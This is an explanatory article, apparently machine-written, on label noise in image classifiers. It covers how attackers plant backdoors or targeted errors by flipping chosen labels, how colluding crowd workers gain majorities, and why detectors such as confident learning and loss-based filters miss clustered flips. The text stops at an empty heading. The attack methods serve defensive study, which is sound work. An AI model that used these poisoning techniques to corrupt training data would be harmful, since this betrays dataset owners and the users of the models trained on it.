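# Label-noise detection and noise-robust training against deliberately flipped labels

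## How does a deliberately flipped label differ from an accidental one?

A supervised classifier learns to sort inputs into categories from training examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label that names its class. People supply many of these labels and other programs supply the rest. A fair number are wrong, perhaps because a worker clicked too fast or because a truck in a very small photograph could pass for an automobile. Researchers call these errors label noise and have built two kinds of tools to deal with them. Label-error detectors look for wrong labels so that someone can remove or correct them. Noise-robust training methods try to produce a good model with the wrong labels still in place.

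Most of this work treats wrong labels as accidents. But an attacker who controls some of the labels can choose which ones to falsify, changing only the recorded class and leaving the photograph untouched. Whether tools built for accidental errors still help depends on how the two cases differ, and the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to this.

Some notation is useful here. Write x for an input, y for its true class and ỹ for its recorded class. Training searches a family of models for the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

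(1/n) · Σ ℓ(ỹᵢ, f(xᵢ))

The loss ℓ is small when f gives the recorded class a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The formula does not include the true class y, so a flexible enough model lowers its loss on a wrong label exactly as it does on a right one. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recount an experiment in which neural networks reached zero training error on completely randomised labels and then failed on new data. In this notation, a label flip is any example with ỹ ≠ y and x unchanged.

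### Models of accidental error

The usual description of label noise is a transition matrix, a table that gives, for each true class i, the probability that the record shows class j. In the general form set out by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, each entry may also depend on the input:

Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(ỹ = j | y = i, x)

Noise models differ in what they let the probability of a wrong label depend on. In symmetric noise, with K classes and a noise rate ε, the recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, and each of the K − 1 wrong classes has probability ε/(K − 1). With ten classes and an 18% error rate, each wrong class has a probability of 2%. Asymmetric noise lets the rates differ by class, so trucks may often be mislabeled as automobiles but never as frogs. In both models, the probabilities don't depend on the input x given the true class, so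 every truck is equally likely to be mislabeled. This is called "class-conditional noise". Instance-dependent noise lets the probabilities depend on x as well, so a blurred truck can be more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one.

Real annotators make instance-dependent errors. Wei and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Three different workers labelled each image. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, and taking the majority label reduced the error rate to 9.03%. Workers confused trucks and automobiles roughly 25 to 30% of the time, far more often than other pairs, and hypothesis tests showed that the errors depended on the image as well as its class.

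Malice appears in this literature, but in a limited form. Wei and colleagues motivate symmetric noise with workers who maliciously assign random labels. Flipping labels at random does much less damage than the same number of carefully chosen flips could do.

### The same 30 flips, placed twice

Suppose a training set has 1,000 correctly labelled examples, 500 of class A and 500 of class B. Forty of the A examples closely resemble one another, as photographs of the same model of truck would. Thirty of the 500 A labels are then flipped to B.

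If the 30 flips fall at random among the 500 A examples, the group of 40 receives 40 × 30/500 = 2.4 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, whereas an attacker puts all 30 in the group.

| | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overall | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| A recorded as B | 30 of 500 (6%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| B recorded as A | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
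| Wrong labels in the group of 40 | about 2.4 (6%) | 30 (75%) |
| Wrong labels among the other 460 A examples | about 27.6 (6%) | 0 |

A class-conditional transition matrix contains only the class-by-class rows, which match across the datasets. Even someone who computed the matrix exactly, using all the true labels, could not use it to tell which dataset came from an attacker. The overall noise rate, the recorded class sizes (470 and 530) and any other summary by class would not help either.

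The two datasets lead the trained model to different predictions for the group. Suppose the model can recognise the group but cannot tell its members apart. Cross-entropy is lowest when each class's predicted probability equals its frequency among the group's recorded labels. Under random flips, about 6% of those labels are B, so the model correctly predicts A. Under chosen flips, 75% are B, so the model predicts B for all 40 examples and for any new example that resembles them. If new data have the same make-up as the training data, the attack lowers overall accuracy by four percentage points and accuracy on the group to zero. Flipping 21 of the 40 labels would have been enough, since that is already a majority.

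A model too simple to separate these 40 examples from the other 460 in class A would average the flips away, because they still make up 6% of the whole class. Flexible models, which most people want, are therefore more vulnerable to this attack.

Accidental flips could in principle produce the attacker's dataset, but this is extremely unlikely. There are about 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ ways to choose 30 examples out of 500, and roughly 850 million of them stay inside the group, so the probability of picking one of these at random is below one in 10³⁹. A guarantee about random noise holds for nearly all possible choices, but an attacker can search for the most damaging one, which may be among the exceptions.

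Deliberate flips formally count as instance-dependent noise if T may be any function of x, since T(x) can set the flip probability at 0.75 inside the group and at zero everywhere else. But the instance-dependent models used in practice add restrictions that make proofs about learnability possible. In one model, the probability of a flip rises toward the boundary between classes; in another, it depends on the parts that make up an image. An attacker has no reason to respect either restriction. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) plots the resulting patterns on a small three-class problem. Symmetric noise scattered the wrong labels thinly through each class, instance-dependent noise gathered them near the boundaries, and flips chosen to do damage formed dense clusters far from any boundary, where an honest annotator would rarely make a mistake. The group of 40 is a cluster of this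 kind.

### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

In general, the attacker chooses the recorded labels to maximize some objective after the victim has trained on them, and can change at most m of the n labels. The number m, or the share m/n, is the flip budget. Budgets of a few percent are typical of recent work on images. For example, in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) let the attacker flip 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the same 3% as in the small example.

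The survey by Zhao and colleagues distinguishes three goals an attacker may have. An untargeted attack tries to lower overall accuracy. This is the crudest goal and the easiest for a victim to notice, because an ordinary test on clean data reveals the drop, although Zhao and colleagues point out that the victim has already paid for the training by then. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with targeted attacks, which change the model's behaviour on particular inputs or individuals. The attack on the group of 40 is targeted, and it barely changes overall accuracy.

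A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, such as a faint wave pattern laid over a photograph. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then predicts whatever class the attacker has picked. The standard attack stamps the trigger onto some training images and also changes their labels, so people generally believed that clean images ruled out a backdoor. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that label flips alone can plant one, using an attack called FLIP. Two numbers measure a label-only backdoor: clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the attacker's class. When Dey and Islam reran FLIP with 1,500 flips, the model classified 99.7% of triggered truck images as "deer", and clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Attack success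 rate needs a baseline, because even a model trained on clean labels misclassifies some triggered images as the attacker's class: 6.1% of dogs as "cat" and 0.1% of trucks as "deer".

FLIP's label changes are less tidy than those in the small example and easier to see at the class level. In Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the 1,500 flips fell on dog images, about 28% of that class, and 1,499 changed the label to "cat". A transition matrix computed from true labels would show this pattern. But honest workers confuse trucks with automobiles at about the same rate, so even a visible spike between two similar classes would not prove an attack. The defender in Dey and Islam's setting also has no true labels from which to compute the matrix. The defender sees the images and the recorded labels, but has no trusted subset, does not know the trigger or the classes involved, and has no sign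 that an attack took place.

Papers differ more in what they assume the attacker knows. Zhao and colleagues sort attacks into white-box (the attacker knows the victim's model and all its training data), black-box (the attacker can only query the model) and grey-box (anything in between). White-box results give a worst case and may overstate what an outsider could do. For label flips, the most useful knowledge is probably the training inputs, because an attacker who cannot see the examples cannot pick out a particular group of them. The FLIP attack, for example, weakens gradually as the attacker sees a smaller share of the images. Annotators have an advantage because they see the images they label.

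### Who gets to write the labels

Modern datasets are too large for their owners to label by hand, so they automate or outsource the work, and Goldblum and colleagues attribute much of the exposure to tampering to this practice. Jha, Hayase and Oh describe two ways a stranger can come to assign the labels, one of which is through a crowdsourcing marketplace. Anybody can sign up there to label images for a small fee, and honest mistakes are common enough to hide labels that a colluding group flips on purpose.

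The other is knowledge distillation, in which a user trains a new "student" model on clean images and takes the outputs of an existing "teacher" model as the labels. Whoever supplies the teacher controls every label in the dataset, with no other labeler to outvote them. The teacher can also return soft labels, which give a probability for each class and so can be manipulated more finely than a single class name. However, a backdoor does not pass from teacher to student by itself. Jha and colleagues distilled a conventionally backdoored teacher with an attack success rate of 99.9% and got a student with a rate of 0.20%, presumably because the student never saw a triggered image. They transferred the backdoor only when they designed the teacher's outputs for that purpose.

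### The arithmetic of collusion

On a crowd marketplace the standard protection is repetition. Several workers label each item and the majority wins. Suppose that three workers vote on each item, that a random draw assigns them, and that 10% of all workers belong to a colluding group. The group holds a majority on an item when it has two or three of the votes:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

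That is 2.8% of items, or 1,400 in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. The same sum for other cases runs as follows.

| Votes per item | Items controlled if 10% collude | Items controlled if 20% collude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 of 50,000 (10%) | 10,000 of 50,000 (20%) |
| 3 | 1,400 (2.8%) | 5,200 (10.4%) |
| 5 | 428 (0.9%) | 2,896 (5.8%) |

The colluders can flip 1,400 labels, about as many as FLIP needs, but they can't choose which ones because the items are assigned at random. If the attacker has a list of 1,500 particular images to flip, the colluders will control 42 of them on average. In the small example, they would control about one member of the group of 40, where the attacker wanted 30. If the colluders instead follow a simple rule such as "call every dog a cat", they flip a random 2.8% of the dogs, which is plain class-conditional noise.

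The sum understates the group's influence, because on a further 24.3% of items the group has exactly one vote, and a single honest mistake in the same direction completes the majority. Coordination also makes wrong votes more likely to agree. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulates two kinds of harmful worker: spammers, who draw a label at random for each task, and colluders, who all give the same label. With ten classes, two spammers on the same item agree one time in ten, while two colluders always agree.

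This calculation assumes that items are assigned to workers at random, but Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* that malicious workers can often choose which items they label. With three votes on each of 50,000 items, there are 150,000 votes in total. A group casting 10% of them has 15,000, enough to place two of the three votes on 7,500 items of its choosing. FLIP's 1,500 flips would take 3,000 votes, or 2% of the total. Chen and colleagues add that items on which honest workers already disagree are the easiest to overturn, and that flips there also look the least suspicious.

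Platforms can do better than a simple majority vote. The Dawid-Skene model, introduced in 1979 and still widely used, estimates a separate transition matrix, or confusion matrix, for each worker. It alternates between guessing the true labels from the workers' estimated reliability and re-estimating that reliability from the guessed labels. Workers who keep disagreeing with everyone else end up with little influence. In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) designed an attack that exploits this mechanism. Their malicious workers vote honestly on items they could not overturn, which raises their estimated reliability and gives their false votes more weight on items where they can decide the outcome. The attack assumes full knowledge of the method and of the honest workers' labels, which is a strong assumption. Chen and colleagues remove the need to know the method by planning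 the attack against a substitute for it.

The weak point of the Dawid-Skene model is its assumption that workers err independently given the true label. Colluders violate this assumption by definition, and *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies collusion as particularly harmful to methods that rely on it. One defence, described in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), lets adversaries depart from the model in any way, but it requires more than K² honest annotators for K classes, so over a hundred for ten classes. It also assumes that adversaries cannot see the honest answers, whereas Miao and colleagues assume that adversaries can see them.

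When an attacker plans the answers, the number of malicious workers is a poor guide to the damage they can do. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) worked with 38 people who rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100. Adding four malicious accounts, about 10% of all workers, raised the average error of the combined ratings to 93.69. This figure does not carry over to class labels, because one extreme number can shift an average a long way, while a vote for a class counts only once.

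Quality control designed for honest errors can even help colluding workers. *Minority Reports* (2025) examines how many repeated labels are needed to keep the chance of a wrong majority below a chosen threshold. It describes a policy that, in simulation, removes 35% of the repeats while almost exactly preserving the majority labels. This saves money when workers are honest, but if some collude, having fewer votes per item generally means they need fewer accomplices to form a majority.

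### Noise that depends on who did the labelling

Many datasets have only one label per item, so there is no vote among labelers. For this case, Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, proposed a noise model in which each labeler labels a separate part of the data and makes their own kinds of errors. They simulated the labelers with neural networks. A good-faith network outputs the class it ranks most likely, while an adversarial one outputs its second choice, the false label that is easiest to mistake for the true one.

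The experiments tested two attacks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). In a data-flooding attack, a single adversary supplies a growing number of labels, which on MNIST reached 49,000 against a combined 9,000 from nine honest labelers. In a multiple-adversaries attack, every labeler supplies the same number of labels, and a growing number of the labelers are adversaries. Three leading noise-robust methods of the time, which were given only one merged dataset, failed as the adversarial share rose. A procedure that used the record of which labels came from which labeler held up under flooding. It trained a model of each labeler and then took a vote among the models on every item, so the flooder had only one vote in ten despite supplying 49,000 labels. This procedure also failed once too many of the labelers were adversaries.

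These experiments provide less evidence about chosen flips than the word "adversarial" suggests. The simulated adversary chooses a clever wrong class, but it mislabels every example it receives rather than selecting which ones to mislabel. It succeeds by volume, supplying 84% of the labels at the top of the flooding range, far more than a 3% budget would allow. Dawson and Polikar do show the value of recording who labelled what, which allows a check on the labeller as well as the label, and they urge dataset builders to keep such a record. Without it, anyone looking for bad labels has only the inputs and the recorded classes to work from.

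## How do confident learning and loss-based filters find wrong labels?

A detector that has only inputs and recorded classes needs something to check each label against, usually a model trained on those same labels. If most of the labels are right, the model learns what trucks generally look like, and a truck recorded as a frog stands out. Confident learning compares each label with the prediction of a model that never trained on that example. Loss-based filters monitor training and flag examples that the network is slow to fit as possibly mislabeled. The standard versions date from 2018 to 2020, and much newer work still builds on them.

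### Confident learning, step by step

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a procedure that works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. It starts with cross-validation, in which the user splits the data into four parts, trains a model on three of them, saves its probabilities for the fourth, and rotates until every example has a held-out prediction. Without this step, a flexible network could memorise a wrong label and then assign it a high probability.

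Write p̂ⱼ(x) for the held-out probability that example x belongs to class j. The next step sets a threshold for each class:

tⱼ = the average of p̂ⱼ(x) over all examples with recorded label j

An example's "self-confidence" is the probability that the model assigns to its recorded label, so tⱼ is the average self-confidence of the examples labeled j. Separate thresholds are useful because networks tend to be more confident about some classes than others. If a model overestimates every probability for "dog", the threshold for "dog" rises too.

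The third step fills in a count table, with recorded labels as rows and likely true labels as columns. An example recorded as class i is counted in row i, column j if p̂ⱼ(x) ≥ tⱼ. If several classes reach their thresholds, the example goes in the column of the most probable one, and if none does, it is left out. MIT's *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, a lecture on the method, illustrates this with photographs of dogs, foxes and cows. The "dog" column in its table counts 100 images recorded as dogs, 56 recorded as foxes and 32 recorded as cows. The 88 images recorded as foxes or cows are the suspected errors in that column.

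Because the table leaves out some examples, the method rescales each row to match the number of examples recorded with that label. It then divides by the size of the dataset to estimate the joint distribution of recorded and true labels. An estimated transition matrix can be calculated from this distribution.

The last step is pruning. The simplest variant deletes every example off the table's diagonal. Other variants use the rescaled table only to decide how many examples to remove, then choose which ones by rank. "Prune by class", for example, removes the estimated number of errors from each class, starting with the examples that have the lowest self-confidence. The user then trains a new model on the remaining examples, giving extra weight to classes that lost many.

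### When the counts are provably right

Northcutt and colleagues assume class-conditional noise, so a perfect model of the recorded labels would give every truck the same "ideal" probabilities, the rates at which trucks receive each label. With these probabilities, the count table puts every wrong label in the right cell, and the estimated joint distribution matches the true one apart from rounding. The proof requires a transition matrix in which the correct label is the most common one within each true class and each label is more common in its own class than in any other.

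No real model outputs ideal probabilities, so a second theorem allows each probability to have a different random error, as long as no error moves a probability across its threshold. Suppose the threshold for "dog" is 0.8 and the ideal probability of "dog" for a dog recorded as a fox is 0.9. The model's probability can then be nearly 0.1 too low, and the method will still find the wrong label. This theorem also requires that no example reach two thresholds at once, but it drops the condition that the correct label be the most common within each class.

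Northcutt and colleagues tested the method under the same noise model, flipping CIFAR-10 labels according to randomly generated transition matrices. With 20% of labels wrong, the simplest variant found 86% of them, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. At 40% noise, the figures were 91% and 78%. Deleting the flagged examples and retraining raised test accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1% at 20% noise and from 60.2% to 86.7% at 40%, but only from 27.0% to 32.4% at 70%. The method also remained effective when most confusions between classes had zero probability, which is closer to real data.

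### Why networks fit correct labels first

Loss-based filters rely on the order in which a network learns, not on held-out predictions. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise and found that networks learn simple patterns, shared by many examples, before they memorise individual examples. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, it predicted the true class for many of the wrongly labelled images, but later it memorised the wrong labels.

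Liu and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a linear model with two classes, so it is no peculiarity of deep networks. The gradient, which tells training how to adjust the weights for class c, is

(1/n) · Σ xᵢ · (pᵢ − rᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the model's current probability of class c for example i, and rᵢ is 1 if the recorded label is c and 0 otherwise. At the start of training, the model's predictions are uninformative, so the term in brackets has about the same size for every example. The sum then follows the majority of labels, which are correct, and the first steps go in the right direction. As the model improves, the term shrinks for correctly labelled examples and grows for wrongly labelled ones. Eventually the wrong labels dominate the gradient, and a model with enough parameters fits them too.

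After a network has learned the true classes but before it memorises wrong labels, wrong labels have a high loss and correct labels a low one. Small-loss filtering therefore treats low-loss examples as clean. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proved that this works in a two-layer convolutional network. In its model, each input combines a signal shared by the whole class with random noise specific to that input, and each label flips at random with a probability below one half. By the end of the first stage of training, the network classifies every training example by its true class, including the wrongly labelled ones. In the second stage, it memorises some of the wrong labels, and its test error rises to at least half the lower of the two classes' flip rates.

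Networks may not always fit correct labels before wrong ones at the very start of training. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that when every update uses the whole training set, a network can at first fit wrong labels faster than correct ones, both in modular arithmetic and on MNIST. Each wrong label contributes a larger gradient than each correct one, and does so at every step. With small batches, the wrong labels differ from one update to the next, and changes that help memorise one batch rarely help with another. Most practical training uses small batches, so this finding qualifies the usual pattern but does not refute it.

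### Two networks that check each other

Filtering by loss can reinforce its own mistakes. If an example with a wrong label slips into the selected set, the network trains on it and its loss falls, which makes it more likely to be selected again. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) tried to prevent this by training two networks together. For each small batch, each network picks the examples with the lowest loss and passes them to the other network, which updates its weights on those examples only. The two networks start from different random weights, so they should make different mistakes, and each can filter out some of the other's.

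In epoch T (one epoch is a full pass through the data), Co-teaching keeps this fraction of each batch:

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

The filter discards almost nothing at first and reaches its full discard rate, τ, after ten epochs, in time to exclude the wrong labels before the networks memorise them. Han and colleagues set τ to the true noise rate, which they assumed they knew. On MNIST, with 45% of each digit's labels flipped to one other digit, accuracy varied widely with τ: it was 66.7% at half the true rate, 87.6% at the true rate, 97.9% at 1.25 times the true rate and 69.5% at 1.5 times.

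On CIFAR-10 with half the labels flipped symmetrically, Co-teaching raised accuracy from 48.9% to 74.0%. With 20% flipped, it was six points more accurate than ordinary training but less accurate than a method that estimates the transition matrix.

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) replaced the fixed discard rate with a statistical model of the losses. After a ten-epoch warm-up on all the CIFAR-10 labels, the algorithm fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to the losses, which consists of two overlapping bell curves, one for low values and one for high. The mixture gives each example a probability w that its loss belongs to the low curve, and DivideMix treats examples with w of at least 0.5 as clean. As in Co-teaching, each of two networks splits the data for the other.

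DivideMix also keeps the suspect images and throws away only their labels. It guesses new labels for them by averaging the two networks' predictions over several distorted copies of each image. For the supposedly clean examples, it blends the recorded label with the network's own prediction p:

new label = w · recorded label + (1 − w) · p

A sharpening step then pushes each label of both kinds toward a single class. The networks train on the combined set with methods from semi-supervised learning, which uses labelled and unlabelled data together.

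DivideMix performed far better than Co-teaching. On CIFAR-10, it reached 96.1% accuracy when 20% of the labels were replaced at random and 93.2% when 80% were. Ordinary training reached 62.9% at its best epoch in the 80% setting. Learning is still possible at 80% because a tenth of the random draws restore the correct label, so 28% of the images in each class are labeled correctly, while each wrong label appears on only 8%.

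With asymmetric noise, where 40% of the labels were changed to a similar class, such as deer to horse, the network fitted the wrong labels during warm-up. Most losses fell close to zero, so the mixture model could barely separate wrong labels from correct ones. Li and colleagues added a penalty for overconfident predictions, which spread the losses out again, and reached 93.4% accuracy. Even noise that isn't adversarial can therefore give wrong and correct labels similar losses if the wrong labels form a pattern that is easy to learn.

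### What newer detectors changed

*ChronoSelect* (2025) still calls the small-loss principle a cornerstone of a vast number of algorithms. Several recent methods keep the principle but change what they measure. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and trains it further on the suspect labels. It records each example's loss at every epoch and summarises the curve with six numbers, including the average loss and the point of steepest fall. These numbers differ between a label the network fits late and one it fits immediately, even if both end with a low loss.

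*LiNC* (2026) gives each example a trust value, learned along with the network's weights, and combines it with a Gaussian mixture. Trust rises when the loss on the recorded label is smaller than the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how undecided the network is, and falls when the loss is larger. Each example therefore has its own cutoff, so an ambiguous image can have a fairly high loss and still keep its label. The argument for this method, as for the earlier methods, depends on early learning.

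Other detectors use features, the numerical description of an input that a network computes before it assigns a class. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) takes features from an intermediate layer, fits one multidimensional bell curve to each class and runs a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better the example fits another class than its recorded one. On several medical imaging datasets, this method found more errors than established detectors without losing precision. In one case, fine-tuning on corrected labels reduced test errors by 33.8%.

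Features help find wrong labels only if those labels have not already distorted them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) measured this distortion in 19 noisy settings. Once a model had fitted the wrong labels, the nearest other class in feature space was the true class for at most 8% of them, because training had moved those examples' features away from their true class. The paper's own method for proposing replacement labels recovered the true class for a median of 73%. While the model had fitted few wrong labels, however, a feature-based score was the best of those compared. These results favour using features from early in training or, better, frozen features from a pretrained model that never saw the labels being checked.

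Another approach is to train a detector on deliberately introduced errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) corrupts the annotations of street scenes and similar images, then trains a network to find the corruptions using the image, its annotations and another model's predictions. Such a detector learns the kinds of error its designers chose to simulate.

### Real human errors

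The best evidence on accidental labeling mistakes comes from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They ran confident learning on ten popular datasets of images, text and audio, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

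| Dataset | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 (20%) |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) |
| IMDB film reviews | 1,310 | 725 (55%) |
| QuickDraw sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 (75%) |
| AudioSet sound clips | 307 | 275 (90%) |

Across all ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average. This is a good result for someone who wants to clean a dataset, because checking 275 images is much less work than checking 10,000. Nobody checked the unflagged labels, so we know little about how many errors the method missed, and the estimated average error rate of 3.3% is a lower bound.

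The 67% precision on artificial noise and the 20% on CIFAR-10's own errors are hard to compare because the artificial dataset had 20% wrong labels and the real one perhaps half a percent. Any detector raises more false alarms per correct flag when fewer labels are wrong. Still, some of the difference probably arises because the images a network tends to misclassify are not always the ones people find ambiguous. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared confident learning's flags on CIFAR-10 with human labels that record how much annotators disagreed about each image. For over 30% of the flagged images, the annotators all agreed.

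Object detection, where labels include boxes drawn around objects, shows a similar gap between artificial and real errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested methods for finding real annotation errors, including missing and misplaced boxes. The best method, which ranked cases by the model's confidence, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 59.3% on KITTI (driving scenes) and 43.5% on COCO (everyday photographs). All the methods did worse than earlier tests on artificial errors had suggested.

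### The 30 chosen flips

All these methods need wrong labels to be scattered among correct ones, as honest errors are. The toy dataset with 500 examples of A and 500 of B shows what happens when they are not. The calculation is idealised and assumes that the held-out model gives every ordinary example a probability of 0.95 for its true class and, as before, gives all 40 look-alikes in the attacked group a probability of 0.75 for B. A real network's probabilities would vary from image to image.

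With scattered flips, the 470 examples recorded as A all have a probability of 0.95 for A, so that is the threshold. The 530 recorded as B include the 30 wrong ones, which have only 0.05 for B. With chosen flips, the thresholds are

t_A = (460 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.25) / 470 ≈ 0.935

t_B = (500 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.75) / 530 ≈ 0.939

| | Scattered flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for A | 0.950 | 0.935 |
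| Threshold for B | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| Probability of A for a flipped example | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Flips counted as errors | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Examples left out of the count table | 0 | 40 |

Confident learning finds every scattered flip. These flips only just reach the threshold for A. If the probabilities varied more, some flips would fall below it, but the variants that prune by rank would probably recover many of those. In the other dataset, the group reaches neither threshold, so it isn't counted in the table. Rescaling then spreads the remaining counts over the full dataset, and the estimated error rate is exactly zero. Northcutt and colleagues list the general problem among the method's failure modes in their test-set study. The method misses an error if the probability of the true class is below that class's threshold.

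Cross-validation does not help. Holding out an example stops the model from repeating that example's own label, but the model can still learn the same wrong label from the group's members in the other folds. If each of the four folds has ten members of the group, a model trains on the other 30, and about 22 or 23 of those have the wrong label. Even if all ten correct labels were in the training folds, the wrong ones would outnumber them by 20 to ten.

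The consistency theorem remains true, and its conditions on the transition matrix hold in both datasets, since the matrices are identical, but its condition on the probabilities fails. The ideal probability of A for any member of class A is 0.94, the overall rate of correct labels in that class, while the model gives the group 0.25. Because 0.25 accurately describes how the group is labelled, a model that fit the recorded labels better would predict 0.25 more consistently.

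Loss-based filters do worse than miss the flips. Once the network has learned the group's label frequencies, the losses are as follows.

| Type of example | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary example, correct label | 0.05 |
| Scattered flip | 3.00 |
| Chosen flip in the group | 0.29 |
| Correct label in the group | 1.39 |

Suppose a filter is given the true noise rate and discards the 30 examples with the highest loss. When the flips are scattered, it removes all 30. In the attacked dataset, it first removes the group's ten correct labels and then 20 of the 30 flips. The dataset now has fewer wrong labels, but the group's ten remaining labels are all B. Co-teaching's second network offers little protection because it is trained on the same labels and would rank the group the same way.

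DivideMix assigns B to the correctly labeled examples wherever its mixture model separates clean labels from suspect ones. If the model flags only the ten correct labels, the algorithm discards them and predicts B for those examples. If it flags all 40, the algorithm predicts B for the whole group, and sharpening raises the probability from 0.75 to 0.90. LiNC's rule also fails here. The group's prediction has an entropy of 0.56, so the rule raises trust in the flipped labels and lowers it in the correct ones.

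A filter could still catch the flips very early in training. The network may not yet distinguish the group from other members of class A, so it would predict A for all of them and the flips would have a high loss. The proofs about early learning do not establish how long this lasts, because their examples share nothing except a class signal. The network might quickly learn to recognise a group that shares strong visual features of its own.

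Another option is to use frozen features, which the attacker's labels cannot change. If the group lies close to the rest of class A in these features, a detector that fits one Gaussian to each class could flag the flips, because the other 460 members largely determine the fit for A. However, such a coarse fit will also flag unusual examples whose labels are correct. A detector that compares each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours would fail even with frozen features, because 29 of the 39 other examples in a flipped example's group also carry the label B.

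A human reviewer could also ignore the thresholds and read through the labels in order of self-confidence, lowest first. This works well as long as the attacker has flipped fewer than half the group, because the wrong labels then have the lowest self-confidence in the dataset. From 21 flips on, when the attack also starts to work, the group's correct labels come first instead. With 30 flips, the list would start with ten A images that are correctly labeled A but that the model confidently predicts to be B.

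## When does a noise-robust loss cancel the effect of wrong labels?

Detectors fail on the group of 40 because they have to decide which labels are wrong. A noise-robust loss avoids that decision by keeping every example and recorded label and changing only the formula ℓ that scores the model's predictions. The aim is for wrong labels to change every model's score without changing which model scores best. This works exactly for random errors, and the short proof also shows where the method fails when an attacker chooses which labels to flip.

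### The symmetric-loss theorem

A loss is symmetric if, whatever the model predicts for x, its values for the K possible labels add up to the same constant:

ℓ(1, f(x)) + ℓ(2, f(x)) + … + ℓ(K, f(x)) = C

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that such a loss tolerates symmetric noise. At noise rate ε, the expected loss for an example with true class y is

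(1 − ε) · ℓ(y, f(x)) + ε/(K − 1) · (the sum of the losses for the wrong classes)

Because the loss is symmetric, that last sum equals C − ℓ(y, f(x)). Write R for the clean risk, the model's average loss against the true labels. Substituting and averaging over all examples gives

noisy risk = (1 − εK/(K − 1)) · R + εC/(K − 1)

The second term is the same for every model. The first term is R times a factor that is positive when ε is below (K − 1)/K, so the model with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk.

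With ten classes and 40% noise, the multiplier is 1 − 0.4 × 10/9, or about 0.56. Two models with true error rates of 10% and 20% would have error rates of 45.6% and 51.1% against the noisy labels. Their order is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, which makes it harder to detect in a small dataset. For the same reason, the allowance for limited data in Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee for finite training sets grows by a factor of 1/0.56, or 1.8. At 90% noise the multiplier reaches zero, because every recorded label is then equally likely whatever the true class.

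The zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error, is symmetric. Any prediction matches one label and differs from the other K − 1, so C = K − 1. But its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so neural networks can't train on it directly. Mean absolute error is the usual substitute. If p is the model's probability for the recorded label, this loss is 2 − 2p, and its values for the K possible labels add up to 2K − 2.

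Cross-entropy, −log p, fails the test. With two classes, its values for the two possible labels add up to 1.39 for a 50/50 prediction and 4.62 for a 99/1 prediction, and the sum has no upper limit. Random wrong labels therefore penalise confident models more than uncertain ones, even when the confidence is justified.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) points out that a flexible enough model trained with cross-entropy on unlimited data would still rank the true class first under symmetric noise, so the case for a robust loss depends on training sets being finite. In practice, the difference can be large. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with the original labels, cross-entropy and mean absolute error both reached 78% accuracy. With 60% symmetric noise, accuracy fell to 31% with cross-entropy and 53% with mean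 absolute error.

### Generalized cross-entropy

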